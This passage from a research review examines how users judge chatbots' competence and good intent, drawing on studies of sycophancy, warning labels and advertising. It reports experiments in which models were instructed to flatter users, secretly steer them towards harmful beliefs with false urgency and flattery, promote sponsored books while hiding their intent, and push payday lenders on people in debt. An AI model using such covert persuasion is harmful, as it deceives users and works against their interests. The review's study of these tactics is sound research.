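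Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested flattery and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots praised the user, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and two kept to a neutral, professional style. Within each pair, one chatbot presented both sides whatever the user thought, while the other adapted to the user's opinion, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks.

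Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed. The questions included whether it was "pretending something just to please its users", which is close to asking about its motives.

| Perceived authenticity (1–7) | Presented both sides | Adapted to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary chatbot | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.71 | 4.09 |

In Sun and Wang's study, adapting to the user made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one more authentic. They suggest that users accept one friendly cue as genuine but start to see two together as a strategy. They estimate that these changes in perceived authenticity somewhat lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and somewhat raised it in the neutral one.

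The evidence for this is fairly weak. Sun and Wang report the crossover for authenticity, not for trust ratings, so the effect on trust depends on a statistical model of how the two are connected. The crossover had a p-value of .033, and judging by the standard errors, neither difference would be convincing alone. Participants also barely noticed the praise, rating the complimentary chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81).

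A chatbot instructed to tell people only what suited their existing opinion received the highest authenticity score. Users can spot gushing praise, but they can't tell from calm agreement alone whether a system is one-sided or honest.

Sun and Wang also measured two kinds of trust that roughly match ability and benevolence. *Cognitive* trust covered whether the chatbot seemed expert and reliable, and *affective* trust covered feelings of care and attachment, including the sense that it would respond caringly to the user's concerns. Agreement made people less irritated and defensive, which was associated with more cognitive trust (an estimated 0.25 points) but no more affective trust (−0.01). Praise gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with somewhat more affective trust (0.27) than cognitive trust (0.16).

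A chatbot that agrees with users may mainly seem well informed, while one that compliments them may mainly seem caring. This would fit Lu and Yin's finding that people think a model more competent when its answers match their own. The idea is tentative because Sun and Wang didn't test whether the two kinds of trust differed in this way.

### Warning people about flattery

If users can't recognise sycophancy themselves, a provider could show them a warning about it, or a regulator could require one. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in their business. Each person discussed their own dispute with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally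 acceptable".

One group saw no label. The others saw a label in a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest label stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human, and it had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. A second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the effects of the two stronger labels in standard deviations, compared with no label.

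| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

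The warnings lowered moral trust, which is closer to benevolence and integrity, slightly more than they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. One would expect this from a warning about flattery, but the effects are all small, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the two kinds of trust fell by different amounts.

Their main conclusion is that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic system without changing its influence on them. This is well supported for people's intention to apologise or make amends. The stronger label almost certainly didn't increase that intention by 0.15 standard deviations or more, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a worthwhile effect. The conclusion is less secure for people's belief that they had been in the right. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are nearly as large as the significant effects on performance trust, and their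 margins of error extend to about −0.2, so the labels could have slightly weakened that belief.

None of the labels significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues think this may be why the chatbot kept its influence, since a warning appeals to deliberate judgment while flattery may work through feelings. They cite earlier research in which flattery still affected people who knew it was insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot generally flatters its users but still believe it is right in their own case.

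### An adviser with a hidden aim

A sycophantic chatbot may do harm without anyone intending it, but in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied an AI adviser designed to do harm. They had 488 people seek its advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example in favour of risky investments, using tactics such as flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority.

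About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted the conversation after the AI's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it contained. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant words, explained the tactic and named the hidden motive it might serve.

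People without these disclosures gave an average rating of 5.02 out of 7 to the statement that the adviser "had good intentions", and their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards its hidden aim on a 100-point scale. With the disclosures, the average rating fell to 3.51 and the shift to 3.3 points.

| Rating of the adviser | Effect of disclosure (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Ethical | −0.85 |
| Had good intentions | −0.84 |
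| Reliable | −0.78 |
| Capable | −0.52 |

Perceived good intent fell more than perceived capability, and with this many participants the gap is probably too large to be chance. Smith and colleagues take this to mean that people didn't necessarily see the adviser as less competent. But perceived capability still fell by half a standard deviation, which is considerable, and reliability, which usually counts as part of ability, fell almost as much as good intent. Someone who learns that an adviser has been distorting the facts has some reason to doubt its expertise as well as its motives.

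Disclosure worked much better here than the warning labels did against sycophancy, probably in part because DISARM pointed to particular sentences and named the motive behind them, while the labels described in general terms what the chatbot might do. The experiments also differed in other ways. It is probably easier to give up a belief one was unsure about than to accept that one behaved badly towards a friend. And some people who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

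DISARM also had an advantage no real product would have, because its tags came from the adviser's own plan, in which the AI recorded the tactic it was about to use. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model given the same task hardly agreed with them. If researchers who know what to look for can't reliably find manipulation in a reply, ordinary users are unlikely to.

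Nobody in the experiment saw false tags on an honest adviser's replies, so it is hard to know whether people recognized the manipulation in the highlighted sentences themselves or simply believed the notice. If they believed the notice, a mistaken one could make people distrust an honest system. Suspicion may also spread to other AI assistants. After people learned the adviser's real aim, their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind fell more if they had used DISARM.

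Even with the tags displayed, users questioned the AI's intentions or told it to stop manipulating them in only 4.6% of their messages. They argued with the content of its advice in 28.4% and did not resist in 40.5%.

### Advertising in chatbots

Money is the hidden motive that users are most likely to encounter. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), Google extended advertising to the AI answers in its desktop search results in May 2025. By November 2026, ads were also running in Google's AI Mode and in ChatGPT (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*). OpenAI's system uses a language model to infer what the user wants from the whole conversation, then holds an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

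In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label every ad, keep it visually separate from the answer and never let it influence the answer. A sample screen shows tips for a potluck dinner, followed by a sponsored enchilada kit and a note that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but didn't explain what the metrics were. If they measured only whether people find the answers accurate, they wouldn't show a fall in perceived goodwill.

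The label is evidence of integrity, like a shopping assistant's disclosure of its commission. The note about independent answers is weaker evidence, since a company that let advertisers influence its answers could print the same sentence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't check the promise without access to the model's training.

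Promises can also become outdated. OpenAI announced in February that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. Search Engine Journal reports that the company's advertising policy now allows some health and finance ads, although the original statement is still in the announcement. In SE Ranking's study of commercial prompts, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, ads appeared on 28.7% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT and 2.6% in Google's AI Mode.

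Some rules that protect users never become cues. OpenAI's *Ad policies* prohibit ads in conversations where a user seems vulnerable in their dealings with the model. A user in that position sees an ordinary chat, so the rule gives them no reason to think better of the company.

### What users notice about paid recommendations

In a small survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), the most common concern about ads was trust and objectivity, including the fear that hidden ads would influence choices without anyone noticing.

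*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives good grounds for this fear. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the group, the model described all the books neutrally, promoted the sponsored ones, or promoted them while hiding the promotion.

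The last column of the table is a score for how many of the books people named as promoted really were promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
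| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting made little difference while the model stayed neutral. When it promoted sponsored books, most people chose one, and only 22.3% reported any bias. Those who noticed bias usually named the promoted books correctly, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious.

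Warning people and labelling the books didn't significantly reduce the share who chose a sponsored one. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 percentage points, so disclosure may help somewhat, but about half of the readers would still have chosen a sponsored book. Readers may have understood that the book was sponsored without realising that the chatbot's enthusiasm was too. The models sometimes undermined the warning by presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

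People who chatted were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, including those whose chatbot was working for the sponsors. Learning which books were sponsored lowered their opinion of their choice only slightly. Participants could swap their book for a dollar both before and after this disclosure. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page.

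The models' techniques closely resembled good service. They connected a book to the reader's own tastes 65 percentage points more often when the book was sponsored. Mao and colleagues counted attentiveness to what would be helpful as part of benevolence, so this attention could look benevolent to readers even though it served the sponsor.

The models also gave caveats and warnings about unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than about sponsored ones. This technique was the one most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book, but it may not have caused their choice, because the models selected their own techniques. In Wang and Benbasat's experiment, a shopping agent that explained trade-offs seemed more honest. A chatbot that criticizes several books may seem more honest too, but admitting a drawback is evidence of honesty only if the drawback applies to the product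 that earns the provider money.

### Advice against the provider's interest

Recommending the cheaper product, or no product, seems to be the best cue that a system serves the user's interests. How much a user can conclude from it depends on how often a self-interested system would do the same.

Maier and colleagues' experiments suggest that an assistant on a website with sponsors would quite often recommend a sponsored option over a cheaper one. Repeating earlier work by Wu and colleagues, they had twelve models act as the assistant on a travel website with sponsorship agreements. Each model had to advise a traveller on two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one costing $1,200–1,500 and another costing $500–700. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. In roughly half of the conversations,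 then, the traveller received seemingly disinterested advice from an assistant whose instructions favoured the sponsors.

Suppose a traveller thinks it equally likely that an assistant is neutral or has such instructions. A neutral assistant always recommends the cheaper flight, and a biased one does so half the time. If the assistant recommends the cheaper flight *n* times in a row, and *s* is the share of the time that a biased assistant would do so, the probability that it is neutral is

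1 / (1 + *s*ⁿ)

If *s* is 0.5, one such recommendation raises the probability from 50% to 67%, and five raise it to 97%. A consistent record is therefore much better evidence than a single generous-looking answer.

But the calculation assumes that the provider isn't trying to build a good record. A shop could recommend the cheaper option on nearly every small purchase and favour its sponsors only on expensive ones. If such a shop recommended the cheaper option 95% of the time, five of these recommendations in a row would raise the probability that a shop was neutral to only 56%. The user would learn most from recommendations on expensive purchases, where the shop would lose the most by being neutral.

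The way a user asks can also change what they see. When Maier and colleagues had the user request a neutral comparison table first, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell to 1.0% for the ten open models and to zero for the other two. The sponsors and instructions had not changed, but the assistant would have seemed fair to a traveller who asked for a table.

In another of their tests, the user described being in financial distress, and the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans, usually at very high interest. The ten open models promoted the lenders in 96% of replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A traveller can compare two prices on the screen, but someone in debt who asks a chatbot for help may not know that it could have recommended something better.

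## When cues of ability or of benevolence matter more

Users often have to weigh cues of ability against cues of benevolence, because an assistant can be clever but cold, or friendly but often wrong. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how much each contributes to trust. They instructed a chatbot to show one of three levels of competence (minimal, medium or maximal) and, independently, one of the same three levels of warmth. Each of 58 participants talked to all nine versions about an assigned topic, such as biology or relationships, and rated each version on seven-point scales.

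| Change in the chatbot's instructions | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.97 | No significant effect |
| Competence, medium to maximal | +0.34 | No significant effect |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +0.54 | +1.02 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.29 (not significant) |

In Kadambi and colleagues' study, raising a chatbot's competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.31 points, while doing the same for warmth increased it by 0.60. Only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. About 85% of competence's effect on trust and 90% of warmth's came from the first step up from the lowest level, so people were mostly withholding trust from a chatbot that was obviously incompetent or cold. There was no sign that the effect of one cue depended on the level of the other (interaction p = .900).

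Participants noticed both kinds of instruction about equally, so the warmth wasn't simply too subtle. But the competent chatbot also helped people more, raising its usefulness ratings by 3.02 points, while the warm one mainly sounded friendlier. The instructions defined warmth as "perceived intent toward others", but no version of the chatbot had a motive to mislead anyone. So the experiment compared useful answers with friendly wording, and can't show how much people care about a system's aims. It also measured trust with only one question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", which people may have taken to mean whether its answers were reliable.

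Each cue also affected the other judgment. Maximal competence raised perceived warmth by 0.86 points, and maximal warmth raised perceived competence by 0.40. If trust follows perceived competence equally closely whichever cue raises it, warmth's effect on perceived competence could account for about half of its effect on trust. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a series of nine studies with 3,895 people, similarly found that describing an AI as more intelligent led people to expect it to be more moral.

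### Earlier experiments with different results

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found that a cue of ability can attract people to a system but lead them to judge it less favorably once they use it. They described a travel chatbot as a "toddler" (warm but not competent), an "inexperienced teenager" (neither), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but not warm) or a "trained professional travel assistant" (both). In one experiment, 80 people read a description and rated how willing they were to try the chatbot. In another, 140 people read one description or none, then planned a trip with the chatbot. Customer-support workers secretly wrote its replies without knowing which description each participant had read, so the chatbot was equally capable in every group.

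| Average rating (1–5) | Competent description | Incompetent description | Warm description | Cold description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it, before use | 2.95 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| Intention to keep using it, after use | 3.42 | 4.25 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Wish to cooperate with it, after use | 3.69 | 4.39 | 4.23 | 3.85 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that people judge the chatbot against what they expected. They are pleasantly surprised when a "toddler" can compare hotels and disappointed when a "trained professional" knows nothing about checked luggage. Warm descriptions didn't backfire this way, and people who read them spent about four minutes longer with the chatbot.

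The advantage of low expectations may be narrow. In a follow-up with 120 people and five descriptions, people intended to keep using the "toddler" significantly more than the three most competent-sounding characters, but the "middle schooler" had no such significant advantage. A human also wrote the replies, which made it easy to exceed low expectations. A bad chatbot described as a toddler would probably just confirm low expectations. Khadpe and colleagues didn't measure trust, and none of the later experiments described here repeated their comparison.

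In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) found that warmth mattered more than competence when people chose a partner. Their 501 participants played a game called Coins with AI players, for money. In the original version, a player earned one point for collecting any coin, but the other player lost two points if the coin was their colour. The researchers had trained some AI players to value only their own points and others to value both players' points. They also made some AI players clumsy by replacing about half their moves with random ones.

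In the first two experiments, 200 people rated the AI players and compared them in pairs. Each extra point of perceived warmth, on a five-point scale, more than doubled the odds of preferring a player, while each extra point of perceived competence lowered them by about 20%. In the third experiment, 301 people played one round with a single AI player and then chose whether to play the next with it or alone. Perceived warmth again roughly doubled the odds of choosing the AI player, and perceived competence made no significant difference. Warmth still predicted people's choices after the researchers controlled for the points they had scored in the game.

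"Warmth" as measured here is much closer to benevolence than a chatbot's tone is. The AI players couldn't write anything friendly, so people had to judge them by whether they left other people's coins alone, and half of the warmth score came from ratings of how "well-intentioned" the players were.

A third set of results concerns AI teammates. In *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023) had 536 people watch a video of a real or fictional AI system and imagine it joining a team they knew. Another 185 people worked in small teams with an AI teammate called Vero, which a person secretly operated. The table shows how strongly ratings of warmth and competence each predicted three responses, with the other rating held constant.

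| Response | Warmth, video | Competence, video | Warmth, real teams | Competence, real teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how the team works | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Recognising the AI's knowledge | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.62 |
| Accepting it as a teammate | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Competence mattered much more than warmth for recognising the AI's knowledge, but the two mattered about equally for changing how the team worked. The first result is partly due to overlap between the questions, since someone who rates an AI as "intelligent" and "skillful" is likely to agree that it "would surely be an expert in our team tasks". Overlap may also explain why competence predicted acceptance more strongly in the real teams, because only their acceptance score included confidence in the AI's ability.

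Kadambi and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence for the finding about knowledge, since it varied competence directly instead of relying on correlations between ratings. It doesn't contradict the finding about Coins, because their chatbot had nothing to gain at anyone's expense.

### Liking, trusting and relying

Whether warmth or competence matters more can depend on the outcome measured, even within one experiment. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, maximal warmth made participants feel closer to the chatbot by 0.76 points and maximal competence by 0.41, but competence had the larger effect on trust. A company that measured only closeness would therefore conclude that it should make its chatbot friendlier, even if improving the answers would do more for trust.

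This behaviour is reasonable because the questions concern different decisions. People can enjoy a chatbot's company without believing what it tells them about medicine. Trying a new app carries little risk, and a description may be the only information they have. Following a specific piece of advice could have serious consequences, so it makes sense to consider whether the advice is right.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured trust, persuasion and reliance together. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered again. The assistant was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used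 praise and emojis. It also either did or didn't relate its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

In each group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Warmth didn't significantly change these decisions or people's trust, but without personal references, the warm assistant reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral one. With personal references, the warm assistant was about as persuasive as the neutral one without them. A developer could therefore judge the same friendly tone harmful, harmless or useless, depending on the measure and on what else the assistant said.

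Yazan and colleagues also measured two kinds of trust after the conversation. People with more "competent" trust, meaning belief in the assistant's ability, were more likely to reject the budget. "Emotional" trust was not significantly related to the decision, but people who had more of it lost less confidence in the experts. These are correlations, and people may have adjusted their trust to fit a decision they had already made. The experiment shows that people relied on the assistant, but it can't show whether they relied on it too much, because the scenario had no right answer.

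Warmth may have had a weak effect partly because the neutral assistant already seemed fairly warm, scoring 4.49 out of 7. Kadambi and colleagues found that raising warmth beyond a medium level hardly increased trust. Adding emojis to an already polite chatbot may therefore do little to increase trust.

### Topic and severity

Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned people to factual topics (biology and US history) or personal ones (healthy living and relationships). In the warmth and competence group, the type of topic made no significant difference to trust (p = .392), even though it seems natural to want competence from a history tutor and warmth from someone giving relationship advice. Personal topics did make the chatbot in that group seem more human-like (4.09 against 3.32) and made people feel closer to it (2.51 against 1.68).

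That comparison shows whether topic changes average trust, but finding out whether warmth matters more for trust when the topic is personal requires testing the interaction between topic and warmth. Kadambi and colleagues included this interaction in their models, but reported only that topic and its interactions explained little extra variation, without a separate result for trust. With 28 people on personal topics and 30 on factual ones, they could easily have missed a moderate interaction. Warmth could still matter more for personal topics, as common sense suggests, but this experiment doesn't support that idea.

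The evidence on severity comes from an experiment that varied both the chatbot's style and the stakes. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao conducted with 447 people in China. Participants first talked about stress with a chatbot that was either warm and empathetic or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma that put people at risk of either non-fatal harm or death. The chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause harm at all.

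In the less severe dilemmas, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In the life-or-death ones, they thought the formal chatbot was more capable of moral choice and feeling, especially when it accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. Style alone had little effect. People also thought a chatbot felt slightly more concern when it was willing to sacrifice one person to save several, perhaps because they took this as caring about the larger number. The content of advice can apparently suggest good intent even when it sounds cold.

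It is hard to judge how much severity matters, because Dolan gives no effect sizes and doesn't say whether people trusted the formal chatbot more when lives were at stake. The chatbot was also always either warm or competent, never both or neither. A preference for the formal style could mean that competence matters more in an emergency, or just that emojis seem inappropriate when someone might die. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary warmth and competence independently, as Kadambi and colleagues did, and test each combination at both levels of severity.

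### Conflicting interests

There is a stronger theoretical reason to expect conflicts of interest to change the importance of each cue. Suppose *a* is a system's ability, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the chance that it aims at the user's good. At full ability, a well-meaning system would gain the user an amount *G*, and a self-serving one would cost the user *L*. The average benefit to the user is

*a* × (*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*)

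A highly able shopping assistant could save a customer $60 if it works for the customer, or cost the customer $60 if it works for the seller. An assistant half as able would save or cost the customer $30. If there is a 90% chance that the assistant works for the customer, the more able one saves $48 on average and the less able one $24, so the customer should want the more able one. If the chance is only 30%, the more able one costs the customer $24 on average and the less able one $12, so the customer would be better off with the less able one.

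Greater ability helps the user only if *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). When people have no reason to doubt a chatbot's aims, they can focus on its ability, as Kadambi and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Higher stakes raise both the possible gain and the possible loss, so higher stakes alone give people no obvious reason to care more about one kind of cue than the other.

The results from the game of Coins fit this reasoning quite well. People preferred a selfish player that often moved at random to one that always played properly, presumably because the random moves made it worse at taking their coins. One participant who met a selfish player, shown as a coloured square on a screen, "felt anger and hatred towards this green character".

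McKee and colleagues didn't test whether conflict caused the preference for warmth, because players' interests conflicted in every version of their game. They also suggest that the instructions may have made people competitive, so that selfishness looked like competence. A direct test would compare the original game with one in which taking a coin never hurt the other player. If conflict makes warmth so important, perceived warmth should predict people's choices much less well in the second game.

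In Smith and colleagues' experiment, disclosing an adviser's hidden aim lowered people's belief in the adviser's good intent more than their belief in the adviser's capability. This result shows that people notice a conflict of interest when someone points it out, but it doesn't show whether they would then choose a less capable adviser with better motives.

### The user's expertise

Experts can check an answer directly, so they may pay less attention to surface cues of ability. But medical expertise doesn't reveal who is paying for a medical app, so cues of benevolence could matter as much to a doctor as to a patient. None of the experiments described here tested this by varying cues of ability and benevolence independently and showing the same cues to experts and novices.

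The closest evidence concerns people's knowledge of AI rather than of the task. Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with seven AI-related items. People who reported more familiarity trusted the assistant's competence less, but were more likely to follow it and reject the experts' budget. Both associations were modest: on a standardised scale, they were −0.14 for trust and 0.18 for reliance.

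Perhaps these people thought they could judge the arguments for themselves and didn't need to think highly of the assistant. They may also have been overconfident, since the self-reported measure could partly reflect confidence. Either way, a survey of trust would have given the wrong idea about which users the assistant influenced most. Yazan and colleagues used AI knowledge only as a control variable and did not test whether it changed the effect of warmth.

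### First impressions and long use

Khadpe and colleagues' reversal suggests that cues of ability work differently before and after use. But the before and after ratings came from different people answering different questions, so they don't show how any individual changed. Still, descriptions probably lose influence once people have better evidence. In McKee and colleagues' earlier game with tokens, two rounds of behaviour revealed much more about an AI player's warmth than a description had.

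In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, during a lecture and then for a ten-day project in spring 2025. After each, the students reported whether their trust had changed.

| Period | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture with a short exercise | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
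| Ten-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

After the project, students mostly attributed their change in trust to what Copilot could do. Of those whose trust had risen, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust had fallen, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Students who had used Copilot before didn't differ significantly from those who hadn't.

The students' explanations suggest that ability continues to matter during longer use, but not that benevolence stops mattering. Shah and colleagues' survey had no question about the aims of Copilot or its makers, and the students had little reason to think about them while trying to add a feature to a program. Ten days of coding also provides plenty of feedback on ability, because users can usually tell when code doesn't work, whereas they might never notice that a recommendation is biased.

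Users get much less feedback on whether personal advice was good. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had information from a survey the participant had completed, and some had neither. Perceived competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated use than on this personalisation. Five days is hardly enough time to find out whether relationship advice worked, so familiarity may have influenced perceived competence more than results did. The study focused on personalisation, not on whether competence or closeness became more important to trust over time.

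People's judgments of AI's ability and benevolence may also diverge as they gain experience. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey study, participants came to see AI as more reliable over time but remained cautious where they saw risks to their data or to fairness. They used it more readily for tasks where they thought it reliable, and less readily where they worried about what would happen to their information. Using AI had given them more evidence of how well it worked, but they could learn little that way about what companies did with their data.

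## How to tell whether a cue deserves trust

Some cues are much better evidence than others, whether the question is how well a system works or whose interests it serves. Liao and Sundar call a cue *warranted* if it meets three conditions:

- *Truthfulness*: the provider uses the cue honestly, without meaning to deceive anyone.
- *Relevance*: the cue reflects the model's real ability, the soundness of its process or the intentions behind it.
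- *Calibration*: the cue leads its intended users to trust that quality about as much as they should.

If a company inflates its accuracy figure, the figure fails the first condition. An attractive layout fails the second because it is unrelated to any of those qualities. A correct accuracy figure fails the third if patients mistake it for their own chance of having migraine.

Calibration is the hardest condition to check, because it depends on the users as well as the display. Liao and Sundar therefore offer a shortcut. A cue is more likely to meet this condition if its users are able and motivated to examine it closely, or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. Whether a rule of thumb is unfounded depends on who uses it. A doctor can reasonably think better of an app that agrees with her, but a patient who is guessing has no good reason to do so.

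### A symptom checker for a patient and a doctor

Liao and Sundar apply these conditions to HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses and sends them to the patient's own doctor to verify. They imagine two users. Eric needs a diagnosis a few times a year, likes new technology, and is no expert in medicine or AI. Jessie is a primary care doctor who is moderately familiar with AI and usually cautious about it. The table shows how likely Liao and Sundar think each cue is to produce calibrated trust.

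| Cue | Eric (patient) | Jessie (doctor) | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | Low | High | Low |
| Accuracy and fairness figures | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Explanation naming the main symptoms | Low | High | Some design work |
| Documentation of data, principles and internal review | High | High | Time and company investment |
| Choice of which personal data to share | Medium to high | Medium | High |
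| Doctors' ratings of earlier diagnoses | High | Not applicable | High |

Unlike Jessie, Eric can't check a diagnosis or an explanation, so he may trust the app because it is a machine, because it confirms his own guess or simply because it offers an explanation. Liao and Sundar suggest showing him several possible diagnoses and how uncertain they are, but acknowledge that people like him may misread the uncertainty. They also suggest showing accuracy information when people first open the app, since first impressions tend to last.

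The app's sleek look and chat window don't meet the relevance condition for either user. An app needs some design, but the provider could make these features less prominent for new users or mention that the design came from a template.

These ratings are informed guesses drawn from earlier research, and no real patients or doctors took part. Eric's "high" for documentation is the most doubtful. It assumes he can safely defer to a certificate from a review board, but the board belongs to the company that makes the app, and a dishonest company could also set one up.

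Doctors' ratings seem more promising because doctors can judge a diagnosis, as long as the company publishes the bad ratings too. People use such evidence when they can get it. The 17 software developers interviewed for *It would work for me too* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) judged AI coding tools partly by the experiences and ratings that other developers shared online. The interviews don't show whether this made their judgments more accurate.

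### Testing a cue by changing the system

*Calibration* can also be tested directly. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes measuring people's trust in a system, making the system better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. If their trust depends on the system's real quality, their trust should change when the quality does.

To apply this to a cue, researchers need a good system and a poor one, each shown with and without the cue. They keep the form of the display fixed but show the content each system would truthfully produce. For example, an accuracy figure would have the same position and typeface for both systems but might be 90% for one and 65% for the other. If the figures were the same, users couldn't use them to tell the systems apart.

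Here are some invented results on a seven-point scale:

| Average trust | Good system | Poor system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| With the cue | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

A company that looked only at average trust would see it rise from 4.6 to 5.9 and might be delighted. But the cue raised trust in the good system by 1.0 point and in the poor one by 1.6, so the difference between them shrank by three quarters. The cue's effect on users' ability to tell the systems apart is

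(6.0 − 5.8) − (5.0 − 4.2) = −0.6

Suppose the ratings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Without the cue, a randomly chosen user of the good system would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the poor one 71% of the time. With the cue, this falls to 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

If the cue also made people's ratings more alike, so that the standard deviation fell to 0.25 points, the smaller difference would separate the systems as well as the larger one did. Ratings also tend to bunch near the top of a scale. Researchers should therefore check whether people follow the poor system's advice more often when they see the cue.

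Researchers can make a similar comparison between a single system's right and wrong answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, displaying a model's full reasoning widened the gap between how often people accepted its right answers and its wrong ones, which is the opposite of the invented result.

People may trust a system too much or too little even when the difference in ratings is large. If the cue had raised the ratings to 6.8 and 6.0, the difference would still be 0.8, but people might trust a dangerous system. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) follows Lee and See in making this distinction between resolution (whether trust changes with a system's capabilities) and calibration (whether trust matches them).

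The test also has to vary the quality that the cue is supposed to reflect. Ventura and colleagues found that people's trust in an assessment correlated at .87 with its estimated accuracy, so a question about trust may mostly measure perceived ability. To test a cue of good intent, researchers could build two shopping assistants that match products to requests equally well, instruct one to favour products that pay a commission, and give both the same friendly tone. If the tone raised perceived goodwill equally for both, it would be useless as evidence of goodwill.

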